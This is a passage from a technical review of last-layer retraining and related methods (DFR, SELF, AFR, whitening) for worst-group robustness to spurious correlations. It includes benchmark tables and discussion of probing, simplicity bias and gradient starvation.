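Kirichenko and colleagues attribute much of DFR's advantage to discarding examples instead of sampling the small groups more often. But the DFR rows also differ in their penalty and averaging, and later results cast doubt on this explanation. LaBonte and colleagues sampled groups equally from half of the validation set, used a fixed L2 penalty, and reached 92.4% on Waterbirds and 87.0% on CelebA. Equal sampling can therefore work well for a last layer with suitable training settings.

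The second precedent is closer to DFR in purpose. Menon and colleagues (2020) dealt with groups instead of classes, and either refitted the classifier or moved its decision threshold. They used training data, which the held-out comparison suggests is the weaker choice.

Rosenfeld and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion at about the same time as Kirichenko and colleagues. They studied domain generalization, where a model must work on a new source of data, such as drawings after training on photographs. They found that standard training had learned features good enough for strong results if they refitted the last layer on the new source. Domain generalization allows no training data from that source, so they called this refitting "cheating" and used it only as motivation. Their own method estimates the mean and covariance of the features in each source and adjusts for the differences.

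### Retraining with fewer group labels

The simplest way to avoid group labels is to balance classes rather than groups in the held-out data. LaBonte and colleagues compared this method with several alternatives. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The CivilComments figures use the simplified version with four groups, so they are not comparable with those from Kirichenko and colleagues.

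| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, classes balanced | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Last layer, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Last layer, classes balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Last layer, 'disagreement' examples | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| DFR (their version) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Balancing the classes nearly matched DFR on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The Waterbirds result is less impressive because each class in the validation set already has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. On CelebA, where men make up only 6% of the blond faces in the validation set, class balancing fell 13 points short of DFR.

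Last-layer retraining often doesn't need fully balanced groups. LaBonte and colleagues varied the amount of data from the worst groups while keeping the total constant. For CelebA, DFR's balanced set had 92 faces per group, and the version with a quarter of that worst-group data had 23 blond men and 161 blond women. Averaged over the four datasets, a quarter of the worst-group data gave 67% of the total improvement over standard training.

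The "disagreement" row refers to selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). It compares the finished network with a copy saved early in training, and selects the held-out examples on which their predicted probabilities differ most. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

where pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities that the finished and early networks give to class k. If the finished network gives the two classes 0.9 and 0.1 while the early one gives 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 1.15. If the early network gives 0.8 and 0.2, it is only 0.04. SELF then fine-tunes the existing last layer on the selected examples, and needs class labels for these alone, sometimes as few as 20.

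Unlike JTT, SELF doesn't assume that the early network relies more heavily on the proxy. This helps on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls during training. Retraining on examples that the finished network got wrong gave 62.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 79.1% for examples on which the early and finished networks disagreed. But randomly chosen examples gave 80.5% on CivilComments and 80.2% on CelebA, so part of SELF's success comes from briefly adjusting the old last layer instead of fitting a new one. SELF still needs some group labels to choose its settings, while class-balanced retraining does not.

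### Automatic feature reweighting

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, combine DFR's frozen features with JTT's use of errors. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) trains a network on 80% of the training data and refits the last layer on the other 20%. Each of these held-out examples gets a weight proportional to

β_y · e^(−γp)

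where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class, γ sets how strongly errors count, and β_y is 1 divided by the number of held-out examples in class y. With γ = 4.4, an example with p = 0.05 gets about 52 times the weight of one from the same class with p = 0.95. A penalty on the distance between the old and new weights keeps the last layer from concentrating entirely on the hard examples.

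Unlike JTT, AFR doesn't have to stop training the first model early, because it identifies errors on data the network has not seen. On Waterbirds, γ = 4.4 gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, close to the 25% each that group labels would allow.

AFR reached 90.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. It beat JTT on all but CivilComments and scored 1 to 6 points below DFR. It took 6% longer than standard training on average, whereas JTT took about three times as long as standard training. Like JTT, AFR uses group labels on validation data to choose its settings, but it needs very few. On Waterbirds, 5 labeled images gave nearly the full benefit, while DFR overfitted to those 5 and did worse than standard training.

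On CelebA, no value of γ came close to balancing the groups. The group with the second-lowest accuracy is 14 times as large as the worst group, so the larger group gets most of the weight when errors are upweighted. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues trained a small network to find the best possible weights from the predictions and class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. Refitting on the same data with true group labels reached 86%. The first model's predictions apparently do not contain enough information to identify the blond men, which also limits JTT.

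### Does retraining help without better balance?

LaBonte and colleagues also reported what they called a "free lunch". They trained a network on 95% of the data, then refitted the last layer on the remaining 5%, balancing the classes both times. On three of the four datasets, this beat class-balanced training on all the data by up to 17 points, even though both parts had the same group imbalance and the method used no group labels.

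*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) investigates why last-layer retraining works. Its first hypothesis was neural collapse, in which the representations of all training examples in a class shrink toward a single point. The majority would determine where that point lies, but held-out data does not collapse, so refitting on it might find a fairer maximum-margin classifier. The experiments didn't support this hypothesis. Collapse had not occurred even after three times the usual training, and the refitted layer was still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps.

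Group balance explained the results better. The researchers varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages, keeping the amount of data fixed. Refitting clearly improved on standard training only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data. Worst-group accuracy after refitting was close to that of a whole network trained at the same ratio, with correlations above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

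LaBonte and colleagues balanced classes by sampling the smaller class more often, which makes worst-group accuracy collapse when the whole network trains for long. A linear layer trained on frozen features doesn't collapse this way, so refitting it recovers the accuracy lost in the first stage. This explains the free lunch on CelebA and CivilComments. AFR fits the same explanation, since its weights improve the balance of the held-out data. However, equal groups are not always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1.

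### Successors and current results

A network can discard important information before its last layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They therefore select features from all layers and fit the new classifier to those, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual features but rescales them. An L2 penalty favors features that vary widely, because they need only a small weight to produce a large margin. If the proxy is five times as large as the core feature, it needs a fifth of the weight and so incurs a twenty-fifth of the penalty. Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the representation so that every direction has the same variance and no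 two are correlated. In a simulation with a proxy of this size that matches the label 90% of the time, the paper's theorem implies that the core feature contributes about 0.97 to the score after whitening and the proxy about 0.02.

Whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary last layer by 13.5 points on Waterbirds, without group labels. It also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the proxy may not be a high-variance feature. Holstege and colleagues added whitening to DFR and AFR, which improved both methods on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets.

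DFR remains a strong baseline after four years. In the 2025 and 2026 comparisons discussed under group DRO, the new methods beat it by at most 0.6 points on Waterbirds and by 1 to 10 points on CelebA, although the largest CelebA lead is over the weaker version of DFR. Much of the progress since 2022 has been in reducing the number of group labels needed.

Very small minority groups remain a problem. Most datasets in the study by Delzer and Bender had 800 training images, and a balanced subset would contain only 32 of them. The most consistent method in the study was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates altered versions of training images to break the link between proxy and label. Delzer and Bender also tried to replace manual group labels with an automatic tool that clusters images by the regions a network relies on, but it worked poorly when the features were complex or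 the groups very unequal.

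## Does successful retraining show that the core feature was there but unused?

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude from the success of DFR that the problem lies in the weights a network gives its features, not in the features themselves. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. A new last layer on frozen features does well on every group.
2. A linear layer can only combine what the features already encode.
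3. The core feature was therefore linearly decodable from the original network's representation.
4. The original last layer did badly on the minority groups.
5. The failure therefore lay largely in the weights of that layer.

Successful retraining doesn't show that the core feature was unused. In the two-feature example, a last layer with weights (1, 2) gets the whole minority wrong even though it gives the core feature nonzero weight.

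### Does the new last layer do well on every group?

Last-layer retraining shows that the core feature was there but unused on Waterbirds and CelebA, where it reaches worst-group accuracies of 92.9% and 88.3%. On MultiNLI and CivilComments, the retrained models still misclassify more than a quarter of the worst group.

These gains depend on how well the held-out data is balanced. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, refitting without any balancing either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of the original. But balanced data can only change which weights the new layer learns, not add information to the frozen features, so step 1 holds however researchers find the weights.

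A last layer refitted on imbalanced data fails in much the same way as the original one, so the original failure came from weights that such data tends to produce rather than from an accident of training.

The same experiments give some support to step 3. Refitting did about as well as training a whole network at the same group ratio, so features learned from imbalanced data must have been about as useful as those learned from balanced data. The match was looser on CelebA, where the correlation was only 0.35 at one of the five ratios.

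### Does the new last layer still rely on the proxy?

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to Waterbirds and to photographs of skin lesions, which the network had to classify as malignant or benign. In the lesion photographs, the proxy was a colored patch on the patient's skin, which appears in nearly half of the benign photographs and none of the malignant ones. To fill the missing group, they pasted patches into malignant photographs in the validation and test sets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

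| Group | Original network | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird, land | 99.6 | 95.6 |
| Landbird, water | 86.5 | 91.3 |
| Waterbird, land | 72.9 | 92.6 |
| Waterbird, water | 96.5 | 95.1 |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

On Waterbirds, the network still relies somewhat on the background after DFR. The original network was 13 points more accurate on landbirds when they were on land, and 24 points more accurate on waterbirds when they were on water. DFR shrinks these gaps to 4 and 2.5 points. The remaining reliance does little to weaken the argument, because the background in the minority groups suggests the wrong label, so the 91% to 93% accuracy there must come from the bird.

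The results for skin lesions are more troubling. Judging by the image counts, each of the 479 malignant test photographs appears twice, once with a pasted patch and once without, so comparing the two versions isolates the patch's effect. The original network did about equally well with the patch (65.0%) and without it (64.4%). If it had treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion, it should have done worse with them. Its errors may therefore be due more to the rarity of malignant lesions, which make up 12% of the training images, than to the patch.

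After DFR, pasting in a patch raises accuracy on malignant lesions by 13 points, so the new last layer seems to treat a pasted patch as a sign of malignancy. It could have learned this from the balanced validation set, where all the patches on malignant lesions were pasted and all those on benign lesions were real. Balancing the groups may therefore have replaced one proxy with another. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch also fell by 17 points, and they became the worst group.

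In Le and colleagues' experiments, the L1 penalty set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero for skin lesions and 65% for Waterbirds. Le and colleagues also compared the features that DFR kept with those it dropped, using activation maps, which show the parts of an image that a feature responds to. Some dropped features responded mainly to patches, and some kept features responded only to the lesion. DFR also kept features that responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one.

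A last layer can keep such mixed features without relying on the proxy. If one feature equals c + s and another equals s, weights of 1 and −1 give exactly c. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) supports this possibility. It reports that a suitable linear transformation gathered core features into one part of the representation, and that linear models using only this part had significantly better worst-group accuracy. But some of Le and colleagues' activation maps for the complete last layer still highlight the patch. They caution that these maps may be inaccurate and that their findings on skin lesions may not carry over to other datasets.

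### What does it mean for features to encode something?

Step 2 is true by construction, but only in a weak sense of "encode". Suppose the representation contains 100 details, such as beak shape or wing color, but no single number for the type of bird. Each detail matches the label 60% of the time, independently of the others. A linear layer that adds them up will be right about 98% of the time. The core feature is linearly decodable, as step 3 claims, but only the new last layer combines the details into the category "waterbird".

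Researchers who probe language models face the same ambiguity, because an accurate probe may reveal what the representation encodes or may have learned the task on its own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to tell the difference. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence as one of 45 types, such as noun or verb. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 labels at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with this task, so the probe must memorize each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

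Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on ELMo, an early language model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large nonlinear one learned random labels almost as well as the real ones. This favors DFR, whose last layer is linear, but even the linear probe got 71% of the random labels right.

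Control tasks can give a clean result. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled the labels for probes of small sequence models. On one task, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode a random task. Its new kind of probe scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, although other tests had suggested that it was unusually selective. Since each random label depends only on the word, a representation that identifies the word already contains what the probe needs.

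The same idea could apply to Waterbirds, where the same 200 species appear in the validation and test sets. A control task would be to give each species a random label, refit the last layer on a balanced set, and test it on new photographs of the same species. A balanced set has far fewer images than features, so a linear layer can fit almost any labels, but memorizing them image by image would not help on new photographs. High accuracy on those photographs would suggest that the features distinguish species and that the last layer merely learns which ones count as waterbirds. However, the random labels may be hard to learn because a balanced set has fewer than three images per species.

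### Would an untrained network do as well?

Another control runs the same probe on a network with random weights. If the probe does equally well there, its success doesn't show what the network learned in training. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) ran this test on a network trained to build molecules. Linear probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy, and the trained network's advantage was at most 0.036 on any property. The probes relied on the input format and the network's design rather than on chemistry learned in training.

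How easily features can be decoded from an untrained network may also influence what the network learns. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes experiments in which several features predicted the label equally well. The trained networks mainly represented the feature that had been easiest to decode before training.

There seems to be no published test of an untrained network on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a related control on Dominoes, a set of artificial images that each show one picture above another. The top picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, is the proxy. The bottom picture determines the label and, depending on the version, shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck.

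In one test, a network was trained on the top halves of the images alone, and its last layer was then refitted to predict the label from complete images. Accuracy was 92.5% when the bottom halves showed digits, 92.1% when they showed clothes and 61.4% when they showed vehicles, although the network had never trained on the bottom halves. A refit that reaches 92% on the digits or clothes is therefore weak evidence that the original training taught the network the core feature.

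Networks trained on the complete images beat this baseline in all three versions when the proxy matched the label 95% or 99% of the time. These networks started from random weights, so they must have learned something about the core feature from the biased data itself. When the match was perfect, they clearly beat the baseline only in the version with digits (99% against 92%).

### Core features that come from pretraining

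Most networks in this literature start from pretrained weights, so Izmailov and colleagues refitted the last layer twice, once before and once after training the rest of the network on the benchmark. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. ConvNext is a more recent image network than ResNet-50, and DeBERTa is a successor to BERT.

| Network | Dataset | Refit before training | Refit after training |
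|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 88.2 | 92.9 |
| ConvNext Large | Waterbirds | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| BERT-Base | MultiNLI | 37.4 | 73.8 |
| BERT-Large | MultiNLI | 34.4 | 76.6 |
| DeBERTa-Base | MultiNLI | 58.5 | 82.3 |
| DeBERTa-Large | MultiNLI | 61.8 | 84.8 |

On Waterbirds, almost all of the relevant information was present before the network trained on the dataset. Izmailov and colleagues do not find this surprising for the ConvNext, which had trained on a larger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a network learns features. Although a successful refit on Waterbirds is good evidence that the network can recognize birds, it is poor evidence that standard training taught it to do so despite the proxy.

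On MultiNLI, by contrast, the pretrained BERT networks were close to chance, which is 33% with three classes. The core feature became decodable during training on data that contained the proxy. The proxy also became easier to decode. For BERT-Base, the worst-group accuracy of a classifier that predicts whether there is a negation rose from 69.9% to 83.6%. CelebA lies between these two cases. One ConvNext reached 88.3% before any training on CelebA, and the best network reached 92.2% after training. In many CelebA networks, gender became harder to decode during training.

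Pretraining also affects what a network can learn from the benchmark. A BERT-Base trained on MultiNLI from random weights reached only 45.4% after a refit, though the negation was decodable with 94.9% worst-group accuracy. For pretrained networks, *Freeze then Train* (2022) argues that standard training can improve or damage the core features, depending on whether the core feature or the proxy is the noisier predictor of the label.

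### Were the weights at fault, or the features?

If robust training methods worked by producing better features, a network trained with group DRO should keep its advantage over a network with standard training when both get a new last layer. Izmailov and colleagues tested this on six datasets. One, FMOW, contains satellite images labeled by land use and grouped by world region. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. CivilComments is the simplified version with four groups, and the group DRO networks use early stopping.

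| Dataset | Standard | Standard, refitted | Group DRO | Group DRO, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 |
| FMOW | 31.4 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 42.5 |

Before the refit, group DRO led by up to 47 points. Afterward, the two methods were within 2 points of each other on every dataset. A refit also failed to improve the best group DRO networks, except on FMOW, where the validation and test images are more recent than the training images. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO succeeds mainly by learning a better last layer. (The sixth dataset, of chest X-rays, has no group labels for training, so they could not use group DRO there.)

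Early stopping and the strong regularization that group DRO needs probably help the last layer more than the features. Without early stopping, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 66.3%, but refitting the last layer raised it to 90.4%, about the same as with early stopping. Among the L2 penalties tested with standard training on CelebA, a penalty of zero gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the refit and the highest after it. Too much regularization also harms the features. On MultiNLI, a very strong penalty cut BERT's refitted accuracy from 73.8% to 39.9%.

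These results compare training methods for a given network, but changing the network can matter much more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on FMOW. Worst-group accuracy after a refit rose roughly linearly with the network's average accuracy on the benchmark. The next table compares the gain from a refit with the gain from a stronger network.

| Dataset | Usual network | Usual network, refitted | Stronger network | Stronger network, refitted |
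|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 97.2 |
| MultiNLI | 66.1 | 73.8 | 81.2 | 84.8 |

On MultiNLI, replacing BERT-Base with DeBERTa-Large gained 15 points, about twice as much as refitting BERT-Base. Most of the shortfall came from the features, so step 5 fails there. On Waterbirds, the two changes helped almost equally. Step 5 is most convincing on CelebA, where none of the 78 networks exceeded 51% before refitting and the best reached 92.2% afterward.

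Step 5 also has a logical gap, because repairing one part of a system can succeed even if something went wrong in another. The original last layer fails on new minority images partly because the feature extractor has memorized details of the training images. If the weights alone were at fault, refitting them on balanced training data should work about as well as refitting them on new data. Refitting on training data achieves 85% of the gain on Waterbirds but only 17% (2.4 points out of 14.5) on CivilComments. New weights still solve much of the problem in both cases, but on CivilComments they seem to do so largely by compensating for memorization in the features.

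The boundary between features and weights is also partly a choice. A ResNet-50 computes each of its 2,048 features at 49 positions in the image and then averages over the positions, mixing those that show the bird with those that show the background. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) keeps the earlier layers frozen but replaces this average with a weighted average, with a learned weight for each position. It reports gains over DFR, which suggests that some usable information about the core feature is lost before the last layer.

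The first two steps of the argument are therefore fairly secure on the image benchmarks, and so is step 3 if it claims only that the core feature is decodable. But it remains unclear why standard training should learn the core feature along with the proxy. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* says that this key assumption still lacks a substantial theoretical justification.

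### Underweighted or unused?

The original networks in these experiments correctly classified 69% to 75% of the worst group on Waterbirds and 44% to 47% on CelebA. They would have misclassified every image in these groups if they had used only the proxy, so they were already using the core feature before any retraining.

Kirichenko and colleagues' test with separate birds and backgrounds points the same way. Scores for the complete images correlated with the scores for each part alone, but more strongly with those for the bird. Since the two parts are independent in the test set and their scores roughly add up, the bird had the larger effect on the score overall. The term "underweighted" therefore also needs care. In the two-feature example, a core feature with the larger weight always determines the prediction, but in a real network the background can override birds that are harder to recognize,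 even if it has less influence on average.

A worst-group accuracy of zero does not show whether the original last layer ignored the core feature or gave it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network on colored digits in five classes, with a color that matched the class 99.5% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 0.0% with the original last layer and 80.4% after retraining it. The original weights on the core feature and the color could have resembled (1, 2), which underweights the core feature, or (0, 2), which ignores it. Both sets of weights get every case wrong when the features conflict, and retraining would correct both.

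To tell them apart, one has to change the core feature and measure the original network's score. Because the last layer is linear, its average response is easy to compute. With w for the original weights:

- core effect = w · (average representation of waterbirds − average representation of landbirds), with the same kind of background;
- proxy effect = w · (average representation on water − average representation on land), with the same kind of bird.

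A core effect of zero means the last layer does not use the feature on average. Positive and negative effects on individual images could still cancel out, so a fuller test would paste different birds onto the same background and record each change in the score.

Swapping a feature is safer than deleting it, because a blank area can carry information of its own. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that in Dominoes, a network may mistake an empty top half for a 1, since a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. Plain grey backgrounds in Waterbirds could similarly mislead a network.

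When there is nothing to swap, researchers can test whether a network uses part of an image by adding noise to that part. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) did this with ordinary ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell by similar amounts whether the noise was in the core regions or the spurious ones, so the networks used both and showed no clear preference for the core. The balance varied by class. In 34 of the 93 classes with at least one spurious feature, adding noise to a spurious feature lowered accuracy at least 20 points more than adding noise to some core feature.

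Interventions inside a network need similar care. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* warns that removing a single direction from a representation does not test whether the network needs that direction. For example, if the representation holds two copies of c, the last layer may still classify every image correctly after one copy is removed.

After a successful refit, the proxy is in the position people often ascribe to the core feature, present in the representation but little used. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* points out that retraining only the last layer changes how much the proxy contributes to the output but does not make it less decodable. Another round of training on biased data could therefore give a proxy such as the background a large weight again.

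## When the core feature is learned poorly or not at all

As the two-feature example showed, noise in the core feature limits how accurate a new last layer can be. If the representation contains only 0.5y plus standard normal noise, where y is the label (+1 or −1), even the best last layer is right only about 69% of the time. With 2y and the same noise, the maximum accuracy rises to about 98%.

Researchers disagree about how often training on biased data severely limits the accuracy that last-layer retraining can reach. Three papers from 2020 describe networks that learned an easy feature at the expense of harder ones. The DFR experiments, by contrast, found core features in networks whose predictions seemed not to depend on them.

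### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules even when more complex ones would also fit the data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. If every positive example lies above zero on some coordinate and every negative one lies below it, the boundary needs only one piece. In a "slab" feature, the two classes alternate along the coordinate, so a feature with five slabs needs four pieces.

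The researchers built datasets in which simple and complex features all predicted the label perfectly. To find out which ones a trained network used, they shuffled the values of some features among the test examples, which breaks those features' link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features left even the networks' output scores essentially unchanged. This held even with 249 complex features and one simple one. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

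An image version, MNIST-CIFAR, joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In all 50,000 training images, a 0 appears with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Combining several networks didn't help, and neither did adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause errors.

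Shah, Tamuly and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. Its inputs have d coordinates, of which one is simple, one has three slabs and the rest are noise. After a number of steps that doesn't grow with d, the weights on the simple coordinate are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate, which have hardly moved from their random starting values. The proof uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which is zero once an example's margin reaches 1. The simple coordinate alone can bring every margin to 1, which leaves no gradient for learning the slabs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined the bias more generally and showed that it occurs in the same type of network.

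A network can predictably do without the core feature when a perfect proxy leaves no errors for it to correct. It is harder to explain why networks relied only on the simple feature in a dataset where that feature was right only 95% of the time and each of the seven-slab features was always right. These networks reached 94% to 95% accuracy on test data and 98.4% to 99.9% on training data, so they must have fitted most of the training examples that the simple feature got wrong in ways that did not generalize. This matches the memorization account of why upweighting fails.

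### Easy features that suppress hard ones

Shuffling a feature can show that the output doesn't depend on it, but the representation may still contain it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested the representation directly with linear probes. Each input had 32 bits. Half carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute, and half carried a hard one based on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of cases, and the researchers varied how often the easy feature matched it, from 50% to 100%.

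When the easy feature predicted the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard feature, which was right more often. The probes could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it had no connection to the label, but they could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear classifiers did little better, so the limits of a linear layer don't fully explain the failure. Individual bits from the hard half were still decodable with about 80% accuracy. The network had kept some of the information needed for the hard feature but had not combined it, and a new last layer cannot compute an XOR from separate bits.

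Hermann and Lampinen also trained image networks on colored, textured shapes. When color and shape predicted the label equally well, the networks mainly learned color. In some layers of one network, shape was harder to decode after training than before. Training on a proxy can therefore damage a core feature that was partly available at the start.

### Gradient starvation

One explanation for this neglect is that an easy feature uses up the training signal. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed a more general theory of the idea.

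As in the maximum-margin argument, an example's gradient shrinks as its margin m grows. With the logistic loss, the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), so once the proxy gives a majority example a margin of 3, that example contributes less than a tenth as much to learning the core feature as it did at the start. The core feature still predicts the label, but the network has little error left to correct.

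The formal definition compares finished networks. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the training data, and z_j* the response of the trained network to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

so that making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one if the training examples link the two. The proof covers very wide networks that behave like linear models. In a small experiment, they moved two curved clusters of points just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them. The network then ignored the vertical coordinate, which it had used before the shift. Longer training, dropout, an L2 penalty and a different training algorithm did not change this.

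The theorem describes how strongly the output responds to a feature. In a network that behaves like a linear model, the features hardly change during training, so a starved feature may still be present. But in an ordinary network, the same gradients also build the features, so starvation could keep the core feature from forming.

The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes the network's squared outputs instead of its squared parameters. This discourages very large margins, so examples that fit the proxy still influence training somewhat. In the theory, the penalty eliminates the interaction between the features.

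### Images joined from two datasets

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the same effects in Dominoes, whose vehicle version has the same design as MNIST-CIFAR. They trained networks from random weights on data in which the top digit matched the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time, then retrained the last layer on balanced data. At 95% and 99%, the retrained networks did almost as well as networks trained only on the bottom halves, even when the bottom halves showed cars and trucks.

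At 100% correlation, the original networks misclassified every image in their worst group in all three versions. Refitting still gave high accuracy when the bottom halves showed digits or clothes, but not when they showed vehicles. Only the version with digits clearly beat the earlier baseline, networks trained on the top halves alone. So there is little sign that the networks learned to recognize the vehicles in images like those Shah, Tamuly and colleagues used, with the same perfect correlation.

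| Experiment | Proxy matches label | Core feature matches label | What the researchers tested | Was the core feature found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, digits and vehicles | 100% | 100% | Output | No |
| Shah and colleagues, seven slabs | 95% | 100% | Output | No |
| Hermann and Lampinen, bits | 50–100% | 90% | Output and representation | Only when the network used it |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, Dominoes | 95% or 99% | 100% | Output and representation | Yes |
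| Kirichenko and colleagues, Dominoes | 100% | 100% | Output and representation | Clearly only for digits |

Kirichenko and colleagues say their results do not contradict the earlier ones, because the MNIST-CIFAR experiments covered only perfect correlation and tested only the output. That explains the difference for images but not for the other two experiments, where the proxy was imperfect. In those two, the core feature was harder relative to its proxy. Hermann and Lampinen also trained on only 256 examples, of which about 51 contradict an easy feature that is right 80% of the time, and their core feature was wrong in 10% of cases. The outcome seems to depend on the strength of the correlation, the difficulty of the core feature, the noise in it and the amount of data, and none of these experiments varied all four.

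### How correlation and complexity slow learning

Qiu and colleagues varied the correlation and the complexity separately. Their inputs were lists of numbers, each +1 or −1, and many of their features were parities. A parity is the product of several of these numbers, so changing any one of them flips the product's sign. Parities of many numbers are much harder to learn than parities of few. The researchers trained networks on an unlimited supply of fresh examples and recorded how long the networks took to learn the core feature.

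Simpler proxies caused longer delays, but even a proxy nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning. A stronger correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the delay increased sharply. Yet even when the proxy matched the label 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. With a limited training set, slower learning also meant lower final accuracy.

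A short calculation shows why the last few percent of correlation matter so much. Let a be the share of examples in which the proxy matches the label. A network that has learned only the proxy does best by giving the proxy's answer a probability of a. Its remaining error is then 1 − a on each majority example and a on each minority example. Weighted by the sizes of the two groups, the total pull toward the core feature is

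a(1 − a) + (1 − a)a = 2a(1 − a)

Without the correlation, a and the pull are both 0.5, so the correlation multiplies the pull by 4a(1 − a), the factor that Qiu and colleagues derive.

| Proxy matches the label | Pull toward the core feature, compared with no correlation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 0% |

The minority group always supplies half of the training signal for the core feature, however small the group is. When the proxy matches the label in 95% of examples, as in Waterbirds, the core feature still gets about a fifth of its usual signal, which can be enough if training is long. With a perfect proxy, the signal disappears. This calculation assumes that the network has already learned the proxy fully and the core feature not at all. A network that learns both together can learn some of the core feature before the signal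 fades.

The proxy's early lead also depends on the correlation. In a simplified model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves that the proxy is learned faster early in training if its strength times 2a − 1 exceeds the core feature's strength. At a = 0.95, a proxy 12% stronger than the core feature meets this condition.

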